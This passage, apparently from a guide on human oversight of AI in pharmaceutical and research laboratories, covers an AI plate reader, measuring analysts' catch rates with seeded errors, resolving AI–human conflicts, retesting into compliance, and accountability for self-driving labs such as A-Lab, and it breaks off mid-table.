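The software should lock the analyst's first entry, so that the laboratory has to resolve any disagreement with the reader by checking the plate. The laboratory would also learn from routine plates how its analysts perform without AI, without running a special study. It would still not know about colonies that both the analyst and the reader missed.

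Another option is to show reviewers more about the AI's reasoning. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a screen that shows confidence scores and explanations, lets people override the AI, and logs what they do. It has no data on how many errors reviewers would catch. The available experiments give little reason for optimism. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. The pathologists who reversed 38 correct estimates also had explanations and marked-up cells on their screens.

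Showing analysts a confidence score can mislead them when the reader has missed a colony. If the reader gives a plate a score of 0.28, just under its threshold of 0.30, showing the score could prompt a closer look. But if it has missed the colony entirely, it may give the plate 0.02, and showing that score would make the analyst more confident in a wrong verdict. It is probably better to use the score to select plates for extra attention without displaying it.

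Workload limits have some support. In the tumour-cell experiment, the countdown made participants rely more on the AI. They reversed 19 correct estimates in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real pressure comes from the volume of samples rather than a clock on each one, so the effect of a 200-plate day could be different. The limit in the appointment is still sensible because an analyst can't examine a plate properly in five seconds, though it doesn't guarantee that an analyst with 30 seconds will use them.

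In a blind second reading, another analyst examines the plate without seeing the reader's verdict or the first analyst's. Doing this for all cleared plates would take another 15.5 hours a month. Rereading a random 10% sample would take less time but would be nearly useless here. If the first analyst catches three in four contaminated plates, 0.3 a month remain among the cleared ones, and the sample would include one of them about every 33 months.

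A blind second reading is much more useful for flags that the first analyst has dismissed. There are only about 100 a month, which a second analyst could read in 50 minutes. If the first analyst has been dismissing one real colony in 32, those 100 plates contain 1.2 contaminated ones, compared with 0.3 among more than 1,800 cleared plates. The second analyst should get the dismissed plates mixed with some confirmed ones, because otherwise they could guess that the first analyst had dismissed them all.

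### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Pickering cannot learn her analysts' actual catch rate from any of these arrangements. Natural errors accumulate too slowly to measure it, at about 17 months for 20 wrongly cleared plates, and she would know only about the ones somebody caught.

The quality unit can test analysts' review by seeding errors. A member of the unit prepares plates with one or two small colonies, gives them dummy sample numbers, and adds them to the day's stack. In a test mode, the software shows "no growth" for these plates. The quality unit keeps a sealed list of the dummy numbers and removes their results before anyone compiles a batch record. Analysts should know that seeding takes place, but not when.

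Suppose the unit seeds five plates a month for four months, and the analysts catch 10 of the 20. The estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. Over that range, about 0.33 to 0.87 of the reader's 1.2 monthly misses get through, or roughly 4 to 10 contaminated plates a year.

That interval is wide, but it is enough to act on. Pickering's assumption of 75% lies just outside it, and 90% is far outside. She can no longer tell an inspector that she expects 3.6 missed plates a year. Twenty plates are too few to show whether her analysts catch a third of the reader's errors or two thirds. If she seeded 100 plates and the analysts caught 50, the interval would narrow to about 40% to 60%.

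Even if the analysts caught 18 of 20, the interval would run from 68% to 99%, which is consistent with her assumption but doesn't prove that they do better than that.

Breaking the score down by analyst would not give strong enough evidence for disciplinary action. If Irena Marek caught 6 of 7 seeded plates, Joan Whitlock 3 of 7 and Hadley 1 of 6, the intervals for Marek and Hadley would still overlap, and Hadley may have had the hardest plates. These results might justify a conversation with Hadley, or more seeded plates for everyone. Analysts who expect punishment will also start looking for the dummy numbers.

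The result depends heavily on which plates the quality unit chooses. Plates with large colonies in the middle of the dish would inflate the score because the reader rarely misses those. The best plates to imitate are those the reader missed in acceptance testing. Seeding also raises the number of errors from one a month to about six, which may make analysts more alert. The measured rate could then be higher than in months without seeding, but the extra alertness is a benefit if the laboratory keeps seeding.

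### What a low override rate can mean

Many companies would rather use the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people change, because they already have that number. A rate near zero could mean that the AI is nearly always right. It could also mean that reviewers accept recommendations without checking them, or that overriding one requires a form that takes ten minutes to fill in.

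At the plate laboratory, the override rate does not distinguish a careful analyst from one who checks the flags but never looks at a cleared plate. Out of 2,000 plates a month, the careful analyst overrides 98 false flags and 0.9 wrongly cleared plates, while the other analyst overrides only the 98 false flags. Both rates round to 4.9%.

Separating the cleared plates from the flagged ones helps a little, because the careful analyst then averages 0.9 overrides a month while the careless one has none. But the careful analyst would also have none in about 40% of months, so it takes several months to tell the two apart.

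A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. In the dermatology study, the physician's first answer was wrong and the model's was right in 171 cases, and in 61 of them the physician didn't adopt the correct answer. A manager who rewarded overrides would encourage more of these errors.

Stockton and colleagues recommend monitoring the performance of the "human–AI team" and finding out why the override rate has changed before responding. The cause might call for more training or a higher autonomy stage for the AI. These responses are nearly opposite, so the override rate alone is not enough to choose between them. The seeded test helps distinguish the cases. If analysts rarely override the reader on cleared plates but catch 18 of 20 seeded errors, the reader is probably performing well. If they catch only 10, they may be deferring to it.

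### The trade in draft Annex 22

The European draft on AI has two clauses on human review, which apply when a model gives input to a person's decision and the company has put less effort into testing that model (the draft's word is "diminished"). The company must write the operator's responsibility into the intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. PIC/S says this may mean reviewing or testing every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

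The consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online interprets this to mean that a company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the person's role in the process. In his experience, monitoring the person is harder than testing the model, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that somebody reviews consistently.

The plate laboratory's figures support him. Suppose Pickering had tested the reader on only 30 plates with growth instead of 200, and it had found all 30. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would then start at about 88%, so it might be missing as many as 4.6 plates a month. To keep the number that both the reader and the analysts miss at 0.3 a month, the analysts would have to catch about 93.5% of the plates the reader missed. Demonstrating that with seeded errors would take about 55 plates with no misses, or 165 if each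 of the three analysts were tested separately. Pickering would have used 170 fewer plates to test the reader, but she would have to retest the analysts from time to time because people get tired, change their habits and leave.

Trading testing for human review makes more sense when testing is difficult and checking is easy. For instance, a company may struggle to assemble hundreds of representative examples to test a tool that extracts dates from old certificates, but an employee can compare each date with the certificate in a few seconds.

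The draft doesn't define "diminished", so a company can't tell how much testing would release it from monitoring its operators. Read literally, the clauses also don't require this monitoring where a company has tested the model fully, even if the safety of the process still depends on the operator. The plate laboratory has tested its reader on 1,200 plates and might reasonably conclude that the clauses don't apply. It would still need to know its analysts' catch rate, because the expected number of missed plates could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.2 a month depending on that rate.

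Treating review as an ordinary manual process could also lead a company to measure the wrong skill. The analysts already take a yearly plate-reading test without the AI. An analyst could find every colony in that test and still miss half the colonies in routine work when the AI's "no growth" result is on the screen.

### Every output or only the exceptions

Some specialists would have a person review every output, while others would test the model thoroughly and have people review only the exceptions. The main argument for reviewing every plate is that a person who sees only flagged plates can't find the plate reader's most dangerous errors. Full review also keeps the analysts in practice, so the laboratory can continue if the plate reader breaks down.

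The argument against reviewing each result individually is that people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens, and a signature on each plate makes the review look more reliable than it is. Some errors also can't be detected by checking results one at a time, such as those of the deviation tool that a company used at the wrong site. For systems that send people only the exceptions, such as automated inspection of filled injection containers, Stockton and colleagues want people to anticipate possible defects during design and then monitor the results as a whole.

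Whether reviewing every cleared plate or only the doubtful ones lets fewer contaminated plates through depends on numbers that a laboratory can measure. Suppose the reader marks cleared plates with scores from 0.10 to 0.30 as "undecided", and that these 150 plates a month contain 0.8 of its 1.2 misses. An analyst who knows the plates are doubtful spends two minutes on each and catches 90% of those misses, or 0.72. The other 0.48 get through, and the work takes 5 hours a month instead of 15.5. Reviewing every cleared plate does better only if the analysts catch more than 0.72 of the 1.2 misses, or more than 60%.

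On these invented figures, reviewing the exceptions would be the better option if the analysts' true catch rate were the 50% from the seeded test. But the interval for that test, 27% to 73%, is too wide to settle the question. The assumption about the scores of missed plates is even less certain. Version 3.2 missed six contaminated plates in acceptance testing at the 0.30 threshold. If four of those six had scores above 0.10, the 95% interval for the true share of misses above 0.10 would run from about 22% to 96%.

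Until she has better figures, Pickering can have the analysts keep reviewing every plate and spend longer on the 150 doubtful ones on the list. If they catch 90% of the misses on the list and half of the 0.4 a month that fall outside it, about 0.28 a month will get through, close to the 0.3 she originally accepted. The extra checking takes 3.75 hours a month. It would be a mistake to make up that time by dropping the review of the other cleared plates before another round of seeded errors has shown how many misses that review catches.

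## Deciding when the AI recommendation conflicts with the evidence

Analysts who check every plate will often disagree with the reader. Suppose they detect 90% of the plates with growth, which is optimistic, and wrongly report growth on 1% of the clean ones. In an average month, they would dismiss about 101 of the reader's flags and report growth on about 20 plates that the reader had cleared. That is roughly six disagreements per working day, and somebody has to decide what to record for each one.

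### Four kinds of conflict

How much weight the AI recommendation deserves depends on what contradicts it. The simplest conflict is with the raw data, meaning the original observation before interpretation. If the AI plate reader reports no growth but the plate has a dozen obvious colonies, the reader's result is wrong. That result is an interpretation of a photograph of the plate, so it can't be evidence against what is visible on the plate itself. The laboratory still has to find out what went wrong, for example whether the photograph shows a different plate.

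The AI's recommendation can also conflict with the result of a reference test, which the laboratory treats as its standard and whose error rates it knows. For a doubtful colony, the reference test is a confirmatory culture, in which an analyst transfers some of the mark to fresh gel and waits to see whether anything grows. The reference result normally prevails, but it can also be wrong. Suppose the culture detects 98% of real growth and comes out positive for 0.5% of clean plates. If the laboratory cultured every plate the reader cleared, it would get about 10.5 positives a month, and only 1.2 of them would be real. A positive culture is much more likely to be real when somebody already had a reason to suspect the plate.

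When the AI recommendation conflicts only with expert judgement, the laboratory does not yet have a test result to settle the disagreement. Irena Marek thinks a faint mark is a colony, but the AI reader has cleared the plate. Both conclusions are interpretations of the same plate and subject to known kinds of error, so the laboratory needs new evidence.

Finally, two models may disagree. For example, version 3.1 of the reader might flag a plate that version 3.2 clears. The disagreement is a sign that the plate is doubtful, and an analyst should then look at the plate instead of using a third model to break the tie. Models trained on similar images tend to make similar mistakes, so a majority vote among them is weak evidence. Under the draft framework posted by the California Water Boards, qualified staff must verify the underlying evidence, not merely whether the AI's answer appears reasonable.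 A different analyst must also be able to reach the same result without the tool.

### Who does what, and in what order

A drug company already has a procedure for chemical results that fall outside their limits, but it may not suit plate results. *Sterility Failures*, a Pharmaceutical Outsourcing article about failed sterility tests, recommends writing a separate procedure for microbiology before anything goes wrong. It should state which department is responsible for each part of the investigation and what would invalidate a test. The plate laboratory might write the following.

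| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold the result | Analyst on duty | Marks the result "pending" and tells the quality unit, which holds the batch |
| 2. Preserve the data and the AI output | Analyst on duty and IT lead | The analyst photographs and refrigerates the plate. The IT lead saves the reader's image, score, version, threshold and log |
| 3. Check the sample and the instrument | Second analyst and IT lead | The second analyst checks the label, incubation and control plates. The IT lead reports any fault in the camera or lighting |
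| 4. Check the intended use | Head of microbiology | Confirms that the laboratory has tested the reader on this type of plate |
| 5. Obtain independent evidence | Second analyst | Cultures the mark once, without knowing whether the reader or the analyst reported growth |
| 6. Decide | Analyst on duty | Signs "growth" or "no growth", using criteria set in advance |
| 7. Record | Analyst on duty | Keeps both original readings with the culture result and the reason for the decision |
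| 8. Escalate if unresolved | Head of microbiology, then the quality unit | The head decides whether more evidence could settle the question. If not, the quality unit decides what to do with the batch |

Preservation comes early because the later steps disturb the evidence. For example, nobody can photograph a faint colony after it has been scraped off the gel. The sample and instrument checks come before the culture because a culture can't correct a swapped label. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Assessing Microbial Contamination* suggests checks for obvious error, such as whether the growth is where contact was made, what the control plates show, and whether other tests from the same session had similar contamination.

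The intended-use check may show that the AI result should be set aside. If the laboratory has never tested the reader on a new, paler gel, the reader's reliability on that gel is unknown, and analysts should read the plate as they did before they had the reader. They should also reread every other plate on that gel, including those the reader cleared without dispute, because a laboratory that sets aside only the inconvenient result is misusing the check.

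The IT lead's role is limited to explaining the system and, if necessary, suspending it. Logs can show whether the software and camera worked normally, but not whether a plate is contaminated. The IT lead may still notice a pattern of missed colonies. If analysts usually find about one plate a day with a colony that the reader missed, five such plates in one day would occur by chance less than once a year, which is a good reason to stop the reader and inspect the camera.

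Marek is a party to the dispute, so someone else runs the culture. She can still sign the result because Pickering has decided in advance what a positive or negative culture will mean.

Some conflicts will stay unresolved because the colony died or mould spoiled the culture. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) lists options for when the evidence falls short of a claim, including collecting more evidence, weakening the claim and narrowing its scope. The paper is a theoretical framework with no laboratory data, but its advice suits culture plates. "Mark resembling a colony, culture invalid" is a weaker claim than "growth" or "no growth", and it is the only one of the three that the evidence supports. The form should have a box for this result, because without one analysts will choose whichever of the other two causes them less trouble.

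### Testing until a result passes

A laboratory under pressure can get around this procedure by repeating the culture until it comes out negative. Drug chemists faced the same temptation long before AI, whenever a test result was out of specification, meaning outside the limits set in advance for the product or material.

The US FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) is non-binding and covers chemistry-based tests, so it applies to monitoring plates only by analogy. Under this guidance, the laboratory supervisor first looks for a laboratory error by reviewing the method with the analyst, examining the raw data, and checking the calculations, instruments and solutions. The supervisor should also check for unauthorised changes to automated calculations, which for a plate reader would include changes to the threshold. If there is no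 clear laboratory error, the quality unit leads a wider investigation that covers production and may include retests.

The company has to set the maximum number of retests in advance and can't change it in response to the results. It may invalidate a result only after documenting an event that could reasonably have caused that result. Without such an event, every result, passing or failing, counts in the decision about the batch. The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for retesting until a batch passes and disregarding the earlier failures.

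Suppose a batch is below its limit, but random variation gives it a 20% chance of passing any single test. If the laboratory retests until the batch passes, the batch has a 67% chance of passing within five tests (1 − 0.8⁵). Averaging can also hide a failure. In one of the FDA's examples, results of 80%, 85% and 105% average 90%, which is exactly the lower limit.

The leading court decision on this is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), in which the US District Court for the District of New Jersey considered the practices of a generic drug maker with 60 products. When Barr's laboratory couldn't explain a failing chemical result, two more analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within limits, Barr released the batch. For example, with limits of 90 to 110, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass. The court held that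 Barr couldn't rely on this rule, because the amount of retesting needed depends on the history of the product and the batch. It also gave Barr no credit for other companies doing the same.

The judge also rejected as extreme the government's claim that a single failing result condemns a batch unless the company can invalidate it. He accepted that analysts sometimes make errors that nobody can trace, so a company may be able to overcome one failing result with enough good evidence. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four, or five out of six, wouldn't be enough, but that seven out of eight might be. The FDA's current guidance gives an example with the same proportion, in which an initial result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. The quality unit might release that batch, but only after a full investigation has found nothing wrong in the laboratory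 or in production.

According to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, the FDA incorporated parts of the ruling into its guide for inspecting quality control laboratories. Pink Sheet also reported that a later consent order required Barr to report all out-of-specification results for reintroduced products to the FDA, except those it had clearly documented as laboratory errors.

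The court was more lenient about microbiology, but a laboratory could easily rely on this too much. The court accepted Barr's retesting of microbiological assays, because living organisms vary, as long as Barr didn't go back to simply disregarding the first result. Those assays use microbes to measure a drug's strength, and the analyst can test the same sample again. A laboratory can't retest the air that a monitoring plate sampled on Tuesday. A plate exposed in the same room on Thursday would be a new sample, and a clean result would be very weak evidence that Tuesday's air was clean. The court also wanted evidence that the original sample was unrepresentative before a company took another.

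Graham (2018), who had inspected contract laboratories for the UK medicines regulator for 13 years, wrote in *Out of Specification Guidance* that the most common deficiency was that companies invalidated results based on assumptions and theories, without real evidence.

### Rerunning a model or changing the prompt

An AI model makes it easier to do what Barr did. Repeating a chemical test takes hours and leaves traces, but an analyst can rerun a model in seconds and discard the first answer by closing the window.

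A static, deterministic reader gives the same result each time for the same image, so rerunning it adds no information. The analyst could get a different result by turning the dish and taking another photograph. Suppose three photographs of one plate score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.08. They average 0.29, just under the reader's threshold of 0.30, so the laboratory records the plate as clean although one photograph scored twice the threshold. The laboratory should allow a second photograph only if someone has first documented a fault in the original, such as condensation on the lid, and it should keep both images and their scores.

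Rerunning a generative language model can produce a different answer even when the input is the same. Suppose a chemist asks a model why a result is out of specification, and 80% of its answers point to a production problem while the other 20% point to a laboratory error. If the answers vary independently, the same calculation as for the failing batch shows that a chemist who hopes for a laboratory error and asks up to five times, stopping at the first answer that suggests one, has a 67% chance of getting it.

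Changing the prompt is quicker still. Asking "Could a dilution error explain this result?" encourages the AI to answer yes. The answer may be a reasonable hypothesis, but the chemist has to test it, for instance by examining the retained solutions, as the FDA recommends. A prompt used in regulated work is part of the method, so the laboratory should change it through an approved procedure and not in the middle of a dispute. If the new prompt is better, staff should also run it on earlier cases, including those where they liked the answer.

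When analysts discard only inconvenient outputs, the pattern is harder to notice because each decision can look sensible. If they questioned the AI reader only when it flagged a plate, their records would show no fault except excessive caution. For test data, PIC/S would require a company to document and fully justify any exclusion, and the same standard makes sense for outputs in routine use. The FDA likewise advises caution about a result that is low but still within limits.

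One fair objection to the plate laboratory's own procedure is that culturing a doubtful mark looks like a retest. However, Pickering wrote the step into the method beforehand, specified one culture, and required it whichever side reports growth. The laboratory would be repeating Barr's mistake if it cultured only the plates it hoped to clear, or ran another culture whenever one came out positive.

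### The arithmetic for one plate

On 9 March 2027, Marek examines a plate and enters "growth" because she sees a small pale colony near the rim. The software then shows her the reader's result, "no growth". How likely is she to be right?

The answer can be calculated from the laboratory's monthly figures if Marek's errors and the reader's are independent. Each month, the reader clears 1.2 plates with growth and 1,862 without. Marek would see a colony on 90% of the plates with growth and on 1% of those without.

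| Plates per month | Growth | No growth | Chance of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader clears the plate | 1.2 | 1,862 | 0.06% |
| Marek then reports a colony | 1.08 | 18.62 | 5.5% |
| Culture is then positive | 1.06 | 0.09 | 92% |
| Culture is then negative | 0.02 | 18.53 | 0.1% |

Marek's report raises the chance of growth about 85-fold, but from such a low starting point that it reaches only 5.5% (1.08 ÷ 19.7). In conflicts like this one, she is wrong about 17 times out of 18. This doesn't mean her eyesight is poor, since about 65% of the colonies she reported would have been real if she had read the same 2,000 plates without the reader. But the reader also flags most of the plates with real colonies, so the plates on which she alone sees growth are mostly clean.

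Marek's errors and the reader's probably aren't independent, so she may detect fewer than 90% of the colonies that it misses. But the reader may also flag the scratches she is most likely to mistake for colonies, so she should make fewer false reports on the plates it has cleared. If she detected 60% and made false reports on 0.5%, the chance of growth would be about 7%. The first effect lowers that chance and the second raises it, and the laboratory would have to count confirmed and unconfirmed reports over a year or so to find out which is larger.

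Holding the result is still right when the chance of contamination is 5.5%. The laboratory would hold about 20 such results a month, and about one would come from a contaminated plate. If it released them all because the reader was probably right, it would release the results of every contaminated plate that the reader missed and the analysts caught, about 13 a year, and the analysts' checks would serve no purpose.

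The costs support the same conclusion. A hold is worthwhile if missing real growth would cost more than about 18 times as much as the hold (1 ÷ 0.055). For a three-day delay costing £3,000, the break-even point is about £55,000. This somewhat overstates the case for a hold, because growth on a monitoring plate doesn't prove that the medicine is contaminated. If only one contaminated plate in 20 meant a contaminated batch, a hold would be worthwhile only if releasing that batch would cost more than about £1.1 million. For an injected medicine, the cost of a recall and harm to patients could plausibly exceed that, but a company making a skin cream might reasonably arrange a shorter check.

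If the culture is positive, the chance of growth rises to 92%. Marek signs "growth", and nobody repeats the culture in the hope of a negative. If the culture is negative, the chance falls to about one in 860, close to the chance for any plate the reader clears, and she signs "no growth".

Marek's authority to reject the verdict matters because it ensures that her doubt has an effect, but it doesn't make her doubt more likely to be correct. Similarly, if Pickering agrees that the mark is a colony, Pickering's opinion is worth as much as a second reading by anyone with the same error rates, even though she is head of the department.

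### Three rules that avoid the investigation

Many procedures settle conflicts with a one-sentence rule. The table compares how three such rules would perform with investigating the conflicts, over a month of 2,000 plates. It assumes that errors are independent and that analysts detect 90% of growth on both flagged and cleared plates.

| Rule | Contaminated plates recorded as clean | Clean plates recorded as growth | Cultures needed |
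|---|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | 4.0 | 20 | 0 |
| The AI wins when it is confident that a plate is clean, and otherwise the human wins | 4.4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The safer result stands | 0.1 | 117 | 0 |
| Culture every disagreement | 0.2 | 1.6 | 121 |
| Second analyst rereads dismissed flags, then culture what remains in dispute | 0.6 | 1.1 | 24 |

A rule that the analyst's reading always prevails has a real advantage, because nobody can blame the machine afterwards. But the final results are then exactly those the analyst would have produced alone, unless a flag from the AI reader prompts a closer look at a plate. Without that effect, which these figures leave out, the company is paying for a second opinion that cannot change the results.

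For the rule "the AI wins above a confidence threshold", the table assumes that the reader's result stands when it scores a plate below 0.10. As in the earlier estimate, 0.4 of the reader's 1.2 misses a month have scores that low. When an analyst sees a colony on one of these plates, the chance of growth is about 2%, compared with about 33% for cleared plates with scores from 0.10 to 0.30. The laboratory could therefore use the score to decide which marks to culture first. Using it to settle the disagreement would discard about four correct sightings a year that nobody else could catch, because the reader is confidently wrong about those plates.

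The PIC/S draft uses a model's confidence to withhold doubtful verdicts, but has no provision for a confident model to overrule a person. The Californian draft places AI that can independently override acceptance criteria or quality-control failures in the top tier, if the laboratory allows it at all. Deferring to a confident model is even harder to justify with language models, because their false statements can have high probability scores, as Drapeau warns.

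"The safer result stands" is a good rule for deciding whether to hold a result, but not for deciding what the result is. Using it for that would put growth in the record for nearly 8% of plates when the true figure is 2%. Production would clean rooms that were already clean, and the false reports would make a real doubling of contamination hard to see. The FDA does want the quality unit to err on the side of caution, but that advice is about batch release, and the unit can refuse to release a batch without anyone recording false growth.

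Sometimes neither the test result nor the AI recommendation is safer to act on. Suppose an analyser reports a dangerously high blood potassium and an AI model attributes it to burst red cells in the specimen. Treating a patient whose potassium is normal could lower it to a dangerous level, and not treating a patient whose potassium is high could stop the heart. The laboratory therefore needs to test a fresh specimen.

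Culturing every disagreement misses almost as few contaminated plates as "the safer result stands" and makes far fewer false reports, but at ten minutes per culture it takes about 20 hours a month. Having a second analyst reread the dismissed flags first cuts the total to about five hours. It also misses 0.4 more contaminated plates a month, and probably more than that, because the second analyst will tend to overlook the same colonies as the first. Pickering could culture every disagreement for three months, then use the results to decide whether the time saved by a second reading justifies the extra missed plates.

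### When there is no time for a culture

A patient may not be able to wait three days, as a drug company usually can. Suppose an AI model classifies a smear of spinal fluid as free of bacteria, but the scientist reviewing it sees some. A culture takes at least a day, and bacterial meningitis can kill within hours. The scientist should phone the doctor immediately, report seeing possible bacteria, mention that the AI didn't detect any, and say when the culture will be ready. The doctor then decides whether to start antibiotics, and can stop them later if the culture is negative. The scientist is accountable for describing the evidence accurately, including how uncertain it is, and for calling again when the culture result arrives.

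A laboratory can often get evidence faster if it accepts a less reliable test. For Marek's plate, an analyst could stain some of the mark and look at it under a microscope within the hour. If the stain detected 80% of real colonies and gave a false positive for 5% of other marks, a positive result would raise the chance of growth from 5.5% to about 48%. A negative result would lower it to about 1.2%, still nearly 20 times the chance for an ordinary cleared plate. The culture should go ahead either way, but the stain would give the quality unit some evidence before the culture result if a hospital were about to run out of the medicine.

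The procedure should define an urgent decision before one arises, based on the harm that waiting would do to a patient. Otherwise, staff could treat every waiting shipment as an emergency. The procedure should also name who may decide at night and at weekends, and require the usual investigation to continue afterwards. Under the FDA guidance, a company could release product despite an out-of-specification result that nobody has invalidated, but only after a full investigation, so a shortage doesn't justify skipping one. A monitoring plate doesn't test the product itself, so the quality unit has somewhat more discretion, but it still can't ignore the plate.

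### When management overrules the reviewer

Suppose the culture from Marek's plate is positive. The production manager tells her that the microbe probably came from her glove, that the clean room was fine, and that she should change the record to "no growth".

The manager may be right about where the microbe came from, but the plate still has growth on it, so the reading stands. The investigation should establish whether the growth came from the clean room, and it should test the manager's theory like any other. The theory has some support if the control plates Marek handled in the same session carry the same microbe, or if the colony is outside the area that touched the sampled surface. If the controls are clean and there is no other evidence that the microbe came from her glove, the theory is an assumption of the kind that Graham kept finding in inspections.

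The quality unit can then decide what the growth means for the batch, and may release the batch over Marek's objection. She isn't accountable for that decision and can't veto it. Whoever makes the decision should sign for it by name and give reasons, and the record should also keep Marek's reading and her disagreement.

A senior colleague may also dispute the reading itself. Pickering, for example, might examine a mark and think it is a bubble. Reviewers make mistakes, and a rule against ever contradicting an analyst would leave those mistakes uncorrected. But Pickering must meet the same conditions as anyone else who answers for a reading, including competence and access to the plate. She should enter her own reading under her own name and let the culture settle the disagreement. If she insists on recording "no growth" without a culture, she becomes accountable for that result, and Marek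 shouldn't have to sign it.

A reviewer also needs someone to go to who doesn't report to the person overruling them. In a drug company this is the quality unit or, in Europe, the Qualified Person, who has to certify the batch anyway. In a clinical laboratory it would normally be the director, but if the director is overruling the reviewer, the hospital has to name somebody outside the laboratory. The plate laboratory's analysts are already allowed to hold any plate. The laboratory could add a rule that only the quality unit can lift such a hold, and that it must give its reasons in writing within one working day. Managers may find this irritating, particularly since about 17 out of 18 of these holds will be on clean plates. They should know that figure before they agree to the procedure, so that nobody later holds a run of negative cultures against the analyst who asked for them.

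## Assigning responsibility in research laboratories where AI chooses experiments

A drug company sets its limits before testing, and someone must sign for each batch before it is released. A research laboratory usually has no batch to release and no quality unit to reject it. Its goal may also change partway through, for example when a chemist seeking a better yield notices an unexpected product and pursues that instead. A published finding stands until someone fails to reproduce it or interprets the data differently, which can take years, so there is no obvious moment when a person has to answer for it.

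The work may also be spread across several organisations. A principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads a project and usually holds its grant, might book two weeks on an automated platform operated by another group in a building run by a national laboratory. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect research tasks to pass along chains of people and AI agents at different institutions. Participants in a German physics workshop, described in *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger and colleagues, 2025), reaffirmed that human researchers remain accountable for scientific outcomes. But a two-week campaign may involve a dozen researchers, and this principle doesn't specify which of them is accountable.

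### How a self-driving laboratory works

King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that autonomously selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments within a defined field. He traces the design to Eve, a robot that tested compounds as possible drugs and used the results to choose which ones to test next. Unlike ordinary laboratory automation, which works through a list that a person wrote, a self-driving laboratory uses each round of results to determine the next experiments.

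A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, is the best-known example. People gave it a list of target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and it then repeated four steps.

- **Proposing.** A model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes for each target, based on similar compounds. A second model suggested the temperature.
- **Running.** Robotic arms mixed the powders and heated them in a furnace.
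- **Measuring.** The robots ground up the product and recorded its X-ray diffraction pattern, a series of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged.
- **Interpreting.** Software estimated which compounds the product contained and in what proportions. If the target made up more than half, A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise, another algorithm used the result to choose a new recipe.

A-Lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that speed, nobody can usefully approve each experiment beforehand. A wrong interpretation also does more damage than it would in a plate laboratory, because it affects the next experiment as well as the record. If the software wrongly reports that it has found the target, the laboratory stops trying to make a compound it hasn't made.

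### Four questions and a person for each

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which AI affects physical experiments. It treats the objective as something that a person or institution supplies, and divides the rest of the work into three feedback loops. These concern which experiment to run next, whether the experiment that took place was the intended one, and whether the record supports the claim. A laboratory therefore has four questions to assign, one about the objective and one for each loop.

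| Question | Accountable person | What that person settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | The PI | The goal, the budget and what will count as success |
| Who chooses the next experiment? | A named campaign scientist in the PI's group | The selection method, and the materials and conditions the AI may use |
| Who controls physical execution and recovery from faults? | The platform operator's scientist on duty | The tolerances, and which faults the robots may correct by themselves |
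| Who decides whether the evidence supports the claim? | A specialist in the measurement, preferably from another group | The tests a claim has to pass |

The campaign scientist is responsible for the method that chooses 21 experiments a day and for its limits, much as a clinical laboratory director is responsible for the rules that release routine results. The facility's safety officer should approve the list of materials first, because an algorithm that optimizes for yield does not account for toxic gases unless someone programs it to.

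Naming a different person for each of the second and third questions helps when a campaign goes badly. Xu and colleagues point out that a badly chosen experiment and a badly performed one both lower a single performance score, so the score can't show which problem to fix. Suppose a recipe specifies four hours at 900 °C, but the furnace cuts out halfway through and restarts itself an hour later, after the sample has cooled. If the system records only the recipe, the algorithm may treat the recipe as a failure and stop selecting it. The operator has to report what happened to the sample, and the campaign scientist has to decide whether the result should count.

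The PI has the most to gain from a discovery, so they shouldn't be the only judge of the claim, just as a system owner shouldn't approve their own changes. The PI still answers for the decision to publish. In a group of four, one person may have to take on the first two roles, but a colleague from a neighbouring group will usually agree to take the last one.

A PI should be free to change the goal to follow up a surprise, but the surprise may be luck. If a campaign measures 20 unrelated properties, and each has a 5% chance of looking exceptional by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Xu and colleagues would count a claim as confirmed only after a test with fresh evidence that played no part in suggesting it. They also warn that measuring the same sample again does not correct any mistake in its preparation. A PI who changes the goal after seeing the results should therefore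 order a new sample before announcing anything.

At a shared facility, some duties continue after an experimental campaign ends. Suppose the operator discovers in June that a furnace used by five PIs has been running 40 degrees too hot since March. Only the operator knows who all five are, so the operator has to tell them, and each PI then has to decide whether to repeat the work or correct a paper. The booking agreement should set out both duties, because by June the PIs' groups will be working on something else. It should also allow the operator and the facility to stop any experiment without the PI's consent.

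### The A-Lab dispute

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023) that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, or 71%. As far as they knew, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58. Staff obtained two more by regrinding and reheating some of the failed samples by hand.

Identification was difficult because the software had no measured diffraction patterns of the targets and had to use patterns simulated from computed structures. Machine-learning models predicted which compounds were present, and an automated version of Rietveld refinement then checked the prediction. In this standard technique, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

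In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. They looked most closely at 36 that A-Lab had classed as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the product. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of them.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
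|---|---|
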